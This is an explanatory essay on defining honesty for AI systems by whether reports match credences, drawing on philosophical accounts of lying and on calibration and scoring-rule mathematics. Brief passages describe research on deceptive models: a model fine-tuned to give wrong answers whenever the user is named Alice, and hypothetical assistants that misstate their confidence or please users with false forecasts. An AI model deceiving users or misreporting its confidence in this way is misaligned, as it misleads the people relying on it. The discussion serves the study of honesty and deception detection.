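# Defining honesty for AI systems by calibration and knowledge instead of intent

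## Lying, honesty, truthfulness and calibration

Several researchers now favour defining an AI system as honest when what it reports agrees with what it knows. This definition omits the intention to deceive, which most accounts of human lying include. It applies mainly to language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own. Judging the omission requires some older ideas from the philosophy of lying and the statistics of forecasting.

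One example can illustrate most of these notions. A user asks an assistant whether it will rain tomorrow, and the assistant gives rain a probability of 0.7, which is its *credence*, c. Its *report*, r, is what it tells the user, which can be a number ("70%") or a plain answer ("it will rain"). The report may not match the credence. Whether such a system really has a credence is open to doubt, but the notions are easier to explain if we assume for now that it does.

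### The traditional definition of lying

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of lying. The most widely accepted one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions:

1. The speaker makes a statement, in words or other conventional signs.
2. The speaker believes the statement to be false.
3. The speaker addresses it to another person.
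4. The speaker intends that person to believe it true.

Suppose the assistant, with its credence of 0.7 in rain, answers "tomorrow will be dry". It has made a statement to someone, and it gives that statement a probability of only 0.3, which is at least close to believing it false. The traditional definition doesn't use probabilities, and some philosophers have objected that believing a statement *probably* false should be enough. The fourth condition is harder to check, because neither the credence of 0.7 nor the words of the answer show whether the assistant answered this way to make the user expect a dry day.

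The second condition concerns belief and the fourth concerns intent, but the other two conditions also involve belief and intent. The first requires a statement, and on the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as commonly accepted, a speaker makes a statement only by uttering words with the intention that the hearer recognise their standard use. The third requires the speaker to believe that they are addressing a person. Removing the fourth condition therefore removes the intention to deceive, but the first still requires a weaker intention to communicate.

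In ordinary life, too, intending to deceive is different from saying what one believes is false. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but doesn't mention their date the night before. Mary intends to deceive John, but she believes what she says, so on the traditional definition she has not lied. A witness, on the other hand, might give false testimony because he fears the defendant's associates, without expecting or wanting anyone in the courtroom to believe him. Many philosophers think he is still lying. They hold that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, and the encyclopedia's entry ranks this as the most important objection to the traditional definition. The idea of defining lying without that intention therefore predates the debate about AI and came from thinking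 about human witnesses.

### Honesty and truthfulness

None of the four conditions requires the statement to be false, although dictionaries often define a lie as a false statement. A lie can be true by accident. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner awaiting execution tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the guards find him there. The opposite case is the honest mistake, where a speaker sincerely states something false.

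Both cases carry over to the weather. Keep the assistant's credence in rain at 0.7, count that as believing in rain, and vary the answer and the outcome:

| The assistant's answer | Tomorrow's weather | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will rain" | rain | yes | yes |
| "It will rain" | dry | yes (an honest mistake) | no |
| "It will be dry" | rain | no | no |
| "It will be dry" | dry | no (accidentally true) | yes |

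*Honesty* here means that the report agrees with the system's *knowledge state*, the information and credences it has when it answers. *Truthfulness* means that the report agrees with the facts. The weather therefore affects whether a report is truthful (last column) but not whether it is honest (third column).

*Truthful AI* (2021), an early and influential treatment of the subject, puts the distinction in logical notation. For every statement S:

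$$\text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

$$\text{Undeluded: } \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

$$\text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

The first two properties together imply the third, because a system that states only what it believes, and believes only what is true, states only truths. The converse fails, since a system could state only truths while believing none of them. A system that believes nothing and never speaks trivially has all three properties, so they are useful only alongside some requirement that the system answer questions.

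*Truthful AI* recommends that society enforce a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, mostly because honesty is hard to check. A developer who wanted a system free to lie could build one so opaque that nobody could identify its beliefs. A company spokesperson can also sincerely repeat what colleagues know to be false. She is honest, but the company has arguably lied, and future AI systems with many interacting parts could produce falsehoods in the same way. These are serious points about enforcement, but truthfulness is not a substitute for honesty, because a truthfulness standard does not distinguish the second row of the table from the third.

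"It will rain" sounds surer than 0.7, so a listener might fairly object to the first two rows as well. *Truthful AI* accepts that a statement more than 50% likely to be true can still be unacceptable if the speaker's manner suggests much more confidence than the statement deserves. If the assistant instead says "70%", its report equals its credence, and no one has to decide how much confidence a bare sentence conveys.

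### Calibration on ten forecasts

A numerical report raises a different question, because one day's weather cannot show that "70%" was right or wrong. For that one needs a run of forecasts and a third quantity, the *frequency* f with which statements of a given kind turn out true. A forecaster is *calibrated* when reported probabilities agree with frequencies. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, write the condition as

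$$P(\hat{y}=y \mid \text{conf}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where ŷ is the model's answer, y the correct one and conf the confidence the model attaches to its answer. In words: of the answers to which the model attaches 70%, 70% are correct.

Suppose the assistant reports "70%" on ten days. If rain falls on seven of them, f is 0.7 and the reports are calibrated, but if it falls on five, f is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2. Ten days is too small a sample to show much, though. Even if each day had an independent 0.7 chance of rain, there would be exactly seven wet days only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer about 15%. Researchers therefore test calibration on hundreds or thousands of questions.

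Real forecasters vary their reports, so one has to group them. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts the reports into groups, takes the gap between average report and frequency in each, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. Suppose the assistant reports 80% on five days, three of them wet, and 60% on the other five, four of them wet. The frequencies are 0.6 and 0.8, each group has a gap of 0.2, and the calibration error is

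$$\tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.6-0.8|+\tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.8-0.6|=0.2.$$

Now throw all ten days into a single group. The average report is 0.7, seven days out of ten were wet, and the error vanishes. The forecasts are the same ones, so a calibration figure always depends partly on how someone drew the groups. (Other measures score each forecast separately, among them the scoring rules that forecasters use to reward accurate probabilities.)

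Calibration compares r with f, whereas honesty compares r with c. The assistant in the earlier example reported "70%" on ten days, and five of them were wet. If its credence was 0.7 each time, every report was honest. Any fault lay in the credences, and more candour would not have fixed it.

### Why intent is awkward for AI systems

People judge a human liar's intent from motive, past conduct and a general familiarity with how people work. They have to infer a language model's intent without that background. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate what this requires with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog has given its owner a false belief. It may have done so because it models what the owner will think, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door.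 One test is whether the dog keeps whining when the owner looks plainly sceptical, in which case it is probably acting from habit.

Their machine counterpart is a model that researchers fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Its answers mislead Alice, but it seems likely that the model is producing a trained response, with no aim of getting her to believe anything in particular. Similarly, if the weather assistant's training rewarded cheerful replies, it might answer "dry" to anyone who mentions a picnic, without any plan to deceive anywhere in the system.

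In principle, one could run the sceptical-owner test on the assistant by telling it that this user never trusts forecasts and seeing whether its answer changes. Smith and colleagues endorse tests of this kind but warn that the results are hard to interpret for language models. A model's beliefs depend on context far more than an animal's do, so the altered prompt may change what the model believes or start it playing a role, and the experimenter cannot tell which of these produced the new answer.

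Even perfect behavioural data would not settle what counts as evidence of intention, because the definition is disputed. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites a standard textbook on multiagent systems that calls trying to define intention formally "the road to hell". In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) concede that no theory of intention for AI agents is universally accepted, then offer their own, which ties an intended outcome to the agent's reasons for choosing as it did. An older tradition, summarised in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defines intention as choice with commitment, where the agent goes on to track whether its attempt is succeeding. An assistant might say "dry" once, because a dry forecast pleases the user, and never return to the matter. It might well intend something on the first account,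 but hardly on the second.

One response is to drop intent but keep belief. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) count a model as lying when it generates statements it believes to be false, whatever its purpose. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) holds that a model's claims about its own confidence can be deceptive whether or not the model pursues a goal, so an assistant that reported 95% confidence when its credence was 70% could count as deceptive. *Truthful AI* drops belief too. It defines an AI "lie" as a falsehood that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth, arguing that the harm is the same whatever the system believes.

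Sceptics can still object to a definition of honesty that leaves out intent. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that current AI systems "can neither lie nor con", since they recombine strings of characters whose meaning cannot matter to them. If that is right, these systems have no beliefs either, and there is no credence for a report to match. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) more moderately calls it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or intentions, or can make assertions at all. It also warns against weakening the definition too far, because researchers who hope to detect lies from a model's internal workings need a notion of lying on which internal states matter. Attributing beliefs also raises some of the same problems as attributing intent. Smith and colleagues observe that training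 a model to give wrong answers in response to a trigger might also have led it to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right. Still, the narrower definition requires establishing only what a system takes to be true, and not also what it is trying to achieve, which is the main argument for it.

### How "honesty" came to include calibration

Writers on language models did not derive their idea of honesty from the philosophers' definition. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. An honest assistant, in their account, gives accurate information and is calibrated, so it should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It should also be candid about its own abilities and knowledge, and imitating the replies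 of a humble expert would not be enough. They acknowledge in a footnote that this concept combines several conditions related to lying, such as stating only truths and causing no false beliefs, and that these can conflict.

A year later, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) explicitly used honesty as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness, though they disclaimed any precise taxonomy. They link calibration to honesty by arguing that a model that gives calibrated answers to the question "do you know the answer to X?" must know something about what it knows. To check whether such answers reflect the particular model or just the difficulty of the question, they trained two models of equal size but with different training data to predict their own success at trivia. The first model's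 average predicted chance of success was 0.463 on questions that only it got right, and 0.408 on questions that only the other got right. The second showed a similar gap, so the models had some self-knowledge, though not much.

By 2024, Li and colleagues had reduced the accumulated definitions to two concepts. *Self-knowledge* is a model's awareness of what it knows and does not know, which lets it decline a question or attach a suitable confidence to its answer. *Self-expression* is conveying what it knows faithfully, whether that knowledge comes from training or from documents it is given. In the rain example, an assistant with poor self-knowledge is sure of rain without any basis, and one with poor self-expression has a credence of 0.7 but says something else.

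Only self-expression is honesty in the sense used in the table above. The survey lists confidently presenting wrong answers among dishonest behaviours, but a model that is wrong and sincerely confident has made an honest mistake. The broader usage persists in the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, whose text on honesty (reprinted in *Constitutional adapters*, 2026) covers tracking the truth and avoiding self-deception as well as not deceiving others. This is a reasonable ideal for an assistant, but it causes confusion when used as a basis for measurement, because better weather data would improve an assistant's "honesty" without changing how faithfully it reports the data it has. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) argues that many honesty tests actually measure accuracy. When its own test measured the two separately, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

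## Lies defined by belief, by credence or by knowledge

If honesty means that a report matches the speaker's credence, we need a rule for when a plain answer, which states no probability, fails to match. The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that what she says is false. It doesn't clearly settle whether an assistant lies when it says "it will be dry" with a credence of 0.7 in rain. Philosophers have found the same problem with human speakers, and have proposed several replacements for the belief condition. These depend on the speaker's credence, on how much less accurate she expects to make the hearer's credence, or on what she knows.

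Below, p is the statement the speaker asserts, c is her credence in p, and h is the hearer's credence in p. Each replacement is a necessary condition for lying, but the speaker may also have to meet others, such as an intention to deceive.

### How false must the speaker think it?

In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili gives the example of Kermit, who has a credence of 0.25 that there are chocolate cookies in the jar but tells Elmo that there are. Marsili thinks Kermit is lying, even though Kermit considers the statement only probably false. Kermit meets Marsili's *comparative insincerity condition*, which requires the speaker to take herself to be more confident that p is false than that p is true. In credences, this means c < 0.5, where c is her credence in p.

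Marsili argues for this cut-off by elimination. In Marsili's *Lying and Certainty*, a politician, George, tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If he is certain that it has none, he is lying on anyone's account. If he thinks it 75% likely to have them, he is overstating his case, but Marsili doesn't think he is lying. For the credences in between, the philosopher Thomas Carson had offered a strong condition (the speaker believes p to be at least probably false) and a weak one (the speaker does not believe p to be true). Let c be George's credence that Iraq has the weapons. If "probably" means 0.75, the strong condition covers c = 0.25 but not c = 0.4, and it is hard to see why only the first would be a lie. The weak condition covers both, but it also covers George when he has no view and says whatever suits the moment, which philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt,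 call *bullshit*. Marsili regards bullshit as misleading rather than lying. The comparative condition includes c = 0.4 and excludes c = 0.5.

The phrase "takes herself to be" requires some awareness of one's own confidence, and Marsili says that a liar must meet the condition advertently. People can usually tell which of two things they find more likely. But a language model might assign p a low probability without being able to detect this, and then it is unclear whether it meets the condition.

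### Knowing that it is false

On the much more demanding *knowledge account*, a speaker lies only if she knows that p is false. This requires that p is false, that she disbelieves it outright, and that she has good grounds for doing so. Benton introduces the idea in *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge* by adapting Mark Twain: "Lying is telling someone something you know ain't so." He expects many readers to reject it at once, and he treats the ordinary belief-based view as orthodoxy for most of his discussion.

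The main argument for the account starts from a popular claim about assertion, that one may assert only what one knows. John Turri, one of the account's defenders, thinks of lying as cheating at assertion, and to cheat is to break a rule knowingly. Marsili, in *Lying*, replies that a speaker can knowingly break this rule without knowing or believing that what she says is false. Someone who asserts p on what she realises is only a hunch knows that she doesn't know p, even if she sincerely believes it. Ben Holguín, another defender, adds the premise that a liar asserts the negation of what she ought to have asserted, but Marsili thinks this premise just restates the conclusion.

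His counterexamples come in pairs. Pinocchio owes a friend 15 lire, has 20 hidden in his schoolbag, and says he doesn't have 15 on him. His twin Bucocchio says the same in the same situation, except that his pocket has developed a hole and some of the money has fallen out. If he has lost more than 5 lire, his statement is true. If he has lost less, it is false, but he is right about that only by luck, and most philosophers deny that a luckily correct belief is knowledge. Either way, the knowledge account implies that Pinocchio lied and Bucocchio did not, although they did the same thing for the same reasons. Marsili cites experiments by Alex Wiegmann and colleagues in which ordinary people consistently judged accidentally true lies to be lies. (Sartre, whose prisoner sent the guards to the cemetery, wrote elsewhere that a liar is in full possession of the truth he hides. By that standard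 his own prisoner told no lie.)

According to Marsili, Holguín argues in defence that people who are alike on the inside must be open to similar criticism, so if Pinocchio deserves some blame, Bucocchio does too, whether or not both lied. Marsili answers that the twins seem *equally* to blame, and that a principle strong enough to imply this would also make attempted murder as bad as murder, which is at least debatable. He then describes twins who are not alike on the inside. Pinocchio, relying on a seance, believes that his grandfather left everything to Auntie Sue, and out of spite he tells her that it all went to charity. His twin tells her the same after hearing about the will from the notary. Only the twin knows that the statement is false, but both appear to have lied.

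Uncertain speakers are another problem for defining lies by knowledge. Suppose a host is fairly sure that he put nutmeg in the curry, but tells a guest with a mild intolerance that he didn't. He can't know that his answer is false, because he doesn't fully believe that it is. Holguín classifies such speakers as bullshitters, who know that they don't know whether p, and treats bullshitting and lying as mutually exclusive. He explains away the other intuitions with similar assumptions. Marsili objects that each assumption makes the account less probable, and that the comparative condition gets these cases right without any of them. His objection is persuasive as an argument about what "lying" means.

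A more direct reason not to base a definition of honesty for AI systems on the knowledge account is that it would undo the separation of honesty from truthfulness. Under that account, an assistant that expects rain but says "it will be dry" would be lying if it rained but not if it stayed dry. Defining honesty by a system's *knowledge state* avoids this problem, since a system can misreport its credences even when they are mistaken.

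### What the hearer loses

*Lying, risk and accuracy* (Krauss, 2017) begins by explaining why people blame liars. People need accurate credences to get what they want, and a liar expects to make a trusting hearer's credence less accurate. Krauss calls the increase in inaccuracy *epistemic damage* and the increase that the liar expects *expected epistemic damage*. Only the first depends on whether the liar's claim is true. The surer the liar is that the claim is false, the more damage she expects and the more blame she deserves.

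On this view, a threshold of belief looks arbitrary. Someone who says it won't rain, with a credence of 0.6 that it will, exposes the hearer to less risk than someone who is sure of rain, but the risk is of the same kind. Krauss compares the belief condition to a law that defines theft as taking property worth at least $100. Taking $40 is a smaller wrong, but it is hard to see why it should be a different kind of wrong. He therefore proposes the *worse-off requirement*: from the speaker's perspective, the expected epistemic damage to the audience with respect to p is greater than zero, assuming the audience trusts her about p at all.

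The Brier score puts numbers on this. A hearer's inaccuracy is (1 − h)² if p is true and h² if p is false. Suppose Kermit expects his answer to move Elmo from 0.4 to 1. If there are cookies, Elmo's score improves from 0.36 to 0, and if there are none, it worsens from 0.16 to 1. Weighting these changes by Kermit's own credences gives

$$0.25\,(0-0.36)+0.75\,(1-0.16)=0.54.$$

For a hearer who moves from h₀ to h₁, the general formula is

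$$D=(h_1-c)^2-(h_0-c)^2,$$

so the speaker expects to do damage whenever the hearer will end up further from her own credence than he started.

Krauss's counterexample to the comparative condition is a speaker with credence c = 0.51 in p whose hearer has no view either way. She asserts p, and his credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected damage D is 0.0841 − 0.0001 = 0.084. She has not lied on Marsili's condition, because she thinks p slightly more likely true than false, but by her own estimate she has made the hearer far too confident. If the speaker's credence varies and the hearer's shift stays the same, D is 0.39 − 0.6c. It falls steadily, with no jump at c = 0.5, from 0.39 for a speaker who is certain that p is false to 0.15 at c = 0.4, 0.09 at c = 0.5 and zero at c = 0.65.

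All of this assumes that the speaker treats her own credence as the best one for the hearer to have. Krauss calls this assumption *immodesty*: a rational person expects her own credences to be more accurate than any others she might adopt. It holds under the Brier score because that score is strictly proper, meaning that a person's expected score is best only at her own credence. Some scores that look reasonable aren't strictly proper. Suppose inaccuracy is the distance from the truth, 1 − h if p is true and h if it is false. Expected damage is then (h₁ − h₀)(1 − 2c), which is −0.006 in the 0.51 case, so the speaker expects the hearer's credence to become slightly more accurate. With this score, raising a hearer's credence does expected damage exactly when c < 0.5, which is Marsili's condition. Krauss says he needs to assume only that accuracy improves as a credence approaches the truth,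 but plain distance satisfies that too, so his counterexample also depends on immodesty. Most epistemologists accept immodesty, and by its standard plain distance is a bad score, because a speaker at 0.51 would prefer to be certain.

### Objections to measuring harm

Expected damage depends on the hearer's prior confidence, and Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, uses this to object to Krauss. Suppose a speaker is certain that p is false, knows that the hearer is certain that p is true, and asserts p anyway. She is plainly lying, but the hearer cannot become more wrong than he already is, so D = 1 − 1 = 0. If the hearer had moved from 0.9 to 0.95, D would have been 0.0925, and the speaker would have met the requirement. Whether she could have lied would then depend on a small difference in the hearer's prior confidence, which is the kind of arbitrary boundary that Krauss disliked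 in the belief condition.

Krauss might reply that a hearer whose credence doesn't change isn't trusting the speaker. Benton finds this implausible, because someone who is ready to believe whatever a speaker says doesn't stop trusting her merely because he already agrees. A better reply would be to change the baseline, comparing the hearer's credence after the lie with the credence he would have had if the speaker had truthfully said that p was false. If he had trusted her, that credence would have been 0, so the lie leaves his credence a full point higher. But expected damage would then measure how much a truthful answer would have helped the hearer, instead of how much the lie harmed him.

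A new baseline does not help with another of Benton's cases. Speaker and hearer both have a credence of 0.8 in p, and the speaker asserts p, expecting the hearer's credence to rise to 0.9. She is trying to tell the truth, but D is 0.01. Krauss never quite says that his requirement is *sufficient* for lying, so he needn't call her a liar. But he does say that expected damage explains why liars are blameworthy, and Benton points out that a truthful speaker who expects to do as much damage as a liar would then deserve as much blame. This can easily happen on the Brier score. The expected damage is 0.04 when a speaker raises a hearer's credence from 0.8 to 1 in something she considers 80% likely, and also when she raises it from 0.9 to about 0.922 in something she is certain is false.

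Krauss discusses a case from an anonymous referee. A speaker thinks it 60% likely that it will rain and knows that the hearer thinks it 90% likely. She also knows that his evidence will keep him from falling much below 60%, whatever she says. To bring him closer to her own figure, she tells him that it won't rain. Her credence in what she says is 0.4, and his rises from 0.1 to about 0.4, so D is about −0.09. She thinks he is better off, and on Krauss's requirement she has not lied. Krauss replies that she doesn't intend to deceive him, so she hasn't lied under most definitions of lying either. But he wants his requirement to work without an intent condition, so he adds that losing this odd case is acceptable given the many that he gains.

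A definition of AI honesty probably shouldn't allow an assistant to say "no rain" to users it considers overconfident about rain. The assistant would be telling them something it thinks is more likely false than true, and users who discovered this could no longer take its answers at face value.

The cases compare as follows, if speakers who are certain that p is false also know it:

| Speaker's credence c | Hearer's credence | More confident that p is false? | Expected damage D | Knows that p is false? |
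|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (cookies) | 0.4 to 1 | yes | 0.54 | no |
| 0.51 (Krauss) | 0.5 to 0.8 | no | 0.084 | no |
| 0 (Benton) | stays at 1 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 0 (Benton) | 0.9 to 0.95 | yes | 0.0925 | yes |
| 0.8 (Benton) | 0.8 to 0.9 | no | 0.01 | no |
| 0.4 (referee) | 0.1 to 0.4 | yes | −0.09 | no |

Philosophers also disagree about *knowledge-lies*, which aim only to create doubt. For example, Luca wants to steal Pietro's winning lottery ticket, so he gives him a wrong address for claiming the prize. He doesn't expect Pietro to believe it, only to become unsure enough to go off and check. Krauss counts most such cases as lies, because the hearer becomes more confident in something false. If Pietro's credence in the wrong address rises from 0.05 to 0.4, D is about 0.16. But *Knowledge‐lies re‐examined* proposes that such a lie works by making the hearer stop trusting all testimony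 on the matter, and that the speaker doesn't mean it as evidence for p. If so, the speaker may not expect the hearer's credence in p to rise, and Krauss's requirement could exclude these lies.

Marsili objects more generally that Krauss confuses defining lies with explaining what is wrong with them. Even if all lies are wrong in the same way, expected damage cannot be what makes them wrong, because Benton's example of a hearer who is certain shows that some lies do no expected damage. A definition has to pick out the right cases before anyone can use it to explain blame. Marsili instead explains the wrong of lying by a norm of sincerity, which speakers violate more severely the less they believe what they say. Other considerations can outweigh this norm, so lying may sometimes be permissible. He still accepts expected damage as a second ground for blame, since most lies are also attempts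 to deceive. He thinks intuitions about the speaker at 0.51 are unclear, as one would expect in a borderline case.

Marsili allows that someone could design a new concept for moral theory or law instead of analysing the ordinary one, but he says that philosophers debating the definition of lying are not doing this. People who write honesty standards for AI systems are mostly designing a new concept, so the ordinary meaning of "lie" matters less to them. They still have a practical reason to prefer Marsili's condition to Krauss's. Applying Marsili's requires knowing only the system's credence and its statement, whereas applying Krauss's also requires knowing what the system expects the hearer to think before and after the statement.

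### Measuring deception by divergence

An informal proposal from an online forum applies much the same idea to deception in general. In place of squared distance it uses *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a statement that is either true or false, the divergence of the hearer's credence from the speaker's is

$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,h)=c\ln\frac{c}{h}+(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-h}.$$

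The speaker deceives the hearer if she expects her statement to increase this quantity. Krauss's speaker at 0.51 increases it by 0.21. The increase from Kermit's statement is infinite, because Elmo ends up certain of something that Kermit thinks may well be false.

An assertion can count as damaging on one measure but not on the other. Suppose an assistant with a credence of 0.9 in rain says "it will rain", and the user's credence rises from 0.8 to 0.99. The squared distance between their credences falls slightly, from 0.0100 to 0.0081, but the divergence rises from 0.037 to 0.144. Both measures correspond to strictly proper scores, so immodesty can't be used to choose between them. Anyone who defines dishonesty by expected damage therefore has to specify the score.

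A second version of the proposal replaces divergence with surprise. The speaker deceives the hearer if she expects her statement to make the truth, as she understands it, more surprising to him. His surprise at something he gave probability h is −ln h. The two versions agree if she treats his credence as independent of the facts, but they differ when he is an expert. Suppose a patient and a cardiologist each give a 10% chance to a heart condition. The patient describes her symptoms honestly, expecting the cardiologist to go to 95% if she has the condition and to 5% if she doesn't. The expected divergence from her own 10% rises from 0 to about 0.26, so on the first version she deceives him. His expected surprise falls from 0.33 to 0.05, so on the second version she doesn't, which is clearly right. The formula for D above has the same weakness as the first version, since it uses a single h₁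 whether or not p is true.

A criterion of this kind covers more than lies, including someone who plays up a minor errand to avoid an invitation and Mary's true but evasive remark about Valentino's illness. It doesn't require intention, but it does require the speaker to have a model of the world, a model of what the hearer thinks, and a way of choosing statements that uses both. That is still a lot to establish about a machine. An assistant might choose sentences because they please users, without representing what users believe, leaving no h₀ and h₁ to compare. The comparative condition would still apply to it if it had a credence.

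### Repeated lies and shifting trust

In the examples so far, a speaker makes one statement to a hearer who trusts her. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, in *Lying, more or less*, simulated what happens over many statements when the hearer adjusts her trust. They adopt the comparative condition and reject Krauss's requirement for the same reasons as Benton. They call a lie *categorical* if c = 0 and *partial* if c is between 0 and 0.5. They suspected that partial lies would do more damage in the long run than categorical ones, since partial lies often turn out to be true and are harder to detect as a result.

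In the simulation a magician has eleven coins, which land heads with probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. He picks one and tosses it 500 times, announcing before each toss how it will land. The player starts with equal credence in every coin and tries to work out which one he is using. Her trust τ in the magician starts at 0.5, and after each toss she sets it to

$$\tau=\frac{\text{correct announcements}+1}{\text{all announcements}+2}.$$

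She also treats the announcements as evidence. If the coin lands heads with probability b, she expects to hear "tails" with probability τ(1 − b) + (1 − τ)b. When τ = 0.5, this probability is 0.5 for every coin, so she ignores the magician. When τ is below 0.5, she takes "tails" as a sign of heads. Trpin and colleagues measured damage by the Brier score of her credences over all eleven coins and ran each setting 1,000 times.

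When the magician always announced the less likely side, he did the most damage with coins that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. With a coin that always landed heads, the player soon learned to reverse what he said, and with a fair coin she learned to ignore him. Across all the coins and lying frequencies tried for this style, she failed to reach a credence of 0.5 in the right coin in 19% of the simulations, while a player who ignored the magician always reached it. But when the listening player did become 99% sure of the right coin, she got there sooner on average than the player who ignored him.

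The formulas explain the result. With the 0.8 coin, "tails" is correct a fifth of the time, so τ settles near 0.2, and the player expects to hear "tails" with probability 0.2 + 0.6b. That probability is higher for more biased coins, so every announcement shifts her belief towards the 0.9 coin, even though the magician always says "tails" and tells her nothing new. With the 0.9 coin she is fairly safe from this error, partly because the only more biased coin never lands tails, so a single tails rules it out. A 0.95 coin, had there been one, would have seemed increasingly likely to her under the same formulas. The finding that strong lies do little harm therefore depends partly on the choice of coins.

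Telling the truth was nearly as damaging. When the magician always announces the *more* likely side of the 0.8 coin, τ settles near 0.8, and the player expects to hear "heads" with the same probability, 0.2 + 0.6b. She drifts towards the wrong coin as before. The damage evidently comes from flat statements about uncertain matters and from a hearer who counts repetitions as fresh evidence, and has little to do with lying itself. This supports part of Krauss's worry about the speaker at 0.51, and Trpin and colleagues conclude that people should flatly assert only what they are highly confident of. They offer their main result as a hypothesis to test in experiments with people, who often cannot check a statement as promptly as the player can. The result held when the player trusted the magician at the start, but weakened when he lied only some of the time.

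### "Probably", "certainly" and percentages

Speakers who are not highly confident can hedge, and Marsili extends his account to hedged statements by comparing the speaker's credence with the credence the sentence expresses. Suppose "certainly" expresses a credence of 1 and "perhaps" a credence of 0.5 (he uses such figures only to rank the words). If George's credence that Iraq has the weapons is 0.75, then "certainly Iraq has them" and "perhaps Iraq has them" are both off by 0.25. Yet most people would find the first more insincere.

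Marsili explains the difference by noting that these words also change how far the speaker vouches for the statement. "Certainly" is a strong commitment, so misusing it is a more serious breach. "Perhaps" can be so weak a commitment that the speaker asserts nothing, and therefore can't be lying. Someone who says "perhaps tomorrow I will buy you an elephant", for example, has promised nothing. Of the two ways of scoring damage, only divergence gives the intuitive result that "certainly" is worse. If a hearer adopts the credence that George expresses, the squared distance from George's own credence is 0.0625 for both words, whereas the divergence is 0.13 for "perhaps" and infinite for "certainly". Divergence gives this ranking because it penalizes false certainty without limit, not because of how far George vouched for his statement.

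On Marsili's account, a speaker who is certain that p is false and says "perhaps p" misleads without lying. This may well be right about the word "lie", but it would leave a large gap in a standard for AI systems, since an assistant certain of rain could tell people planning a picnic that perhaps it will stay dry. Comparing reports with credences closes the gap, because "perhaps" expresses a credence of about 0.5 and the assistant's credence in a dry day is 0.

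Percentages remove most of these difficulties, because we can then compare r with c directly. Trpin and colleagues describe a weatherman whose models give a 70% chance of sun. He can say "it will be sunny" without much fault, but if he says there is a 50% chance of sun, he is stating something he believes outright to be false, so even the traditional definition of lying applies. His viewers still can't see c, only his percentages and the weather that follows.

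## Why calibration alone does not make a report honest

Viewers can check a forecaster's percentages for calibration without seeing his credences. But good calibration is weak evidence of honesty, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while concealing almost everything he knows.

### Report, credence and frequency

Honesty requires the report r to match the credence c for every statement, but calibration requires r to match the frequency f only on average. A system has sound self-knowledge if c matches f, so that 70% of the statements to which it gives a credence of 0.7 are true, and likewise for its other credences.

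When a system is always honest, r and c are the same number, so either both match f or neither does. A dishonest system can show any combination:

| Credence c | Frequency f | Report r | Honest (r = c)? | Report matches f? | Credence matches f? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | yes | no | no |
| 0.9 in half the cases, 0.1 in the rest | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
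| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | no | yes | no |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.95 | no | no | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.99 | no | no | no |

An observer who checks only calibration would approve of the third and fourth rows, where the system misreports its credence every time. Poor calibration is just as hard to interpret. Across the question sets in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence on average and answered 79% of the questions correctly. These averages don't show whether the models really were that confident and were honestly mistaken, as in the second row, or had credences nearer to 79% and exaggerated, as in the fifth.

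### A forecaster who always says 50%

The third row is the main counterexample. Suppose an assistant forecasts rain for many towns. It has accurate credences of 90% for half of them and 10% for the rest, but it reports 50% for every town. Rain falls in half the towns, so its reports are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide where to take an umbrella.

The Brier score does register the difference. An honest report of 0.9 has an expected score of

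$$0.9\,(0.9-1)^2+0.1\,(0.9-0)^2=0.09,$$

and an honest report of 0.1 has the same. A report of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the weather. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, use these very probabilities to show where the extra 0.16 comes from. Let y be the outcome (1 or 0), q the best probability given the information the forecaster had, and f the frequency among cases with the same report. Then the average Brier score splits into three parts:

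$$\overline{(r-y)^2}=\overline{(r-f)^2}+\overline{(f-q)^2}+\overline{q(1-q)}.$$

The first part is miscalibration, the second is information that the forecaster had but that is missing from the reports, and the third is uncertainty that nobody with the same information could remove. For the constant forecaster, the parts are 0, 0.16 and 0.09, and a calibration test measures only the first.

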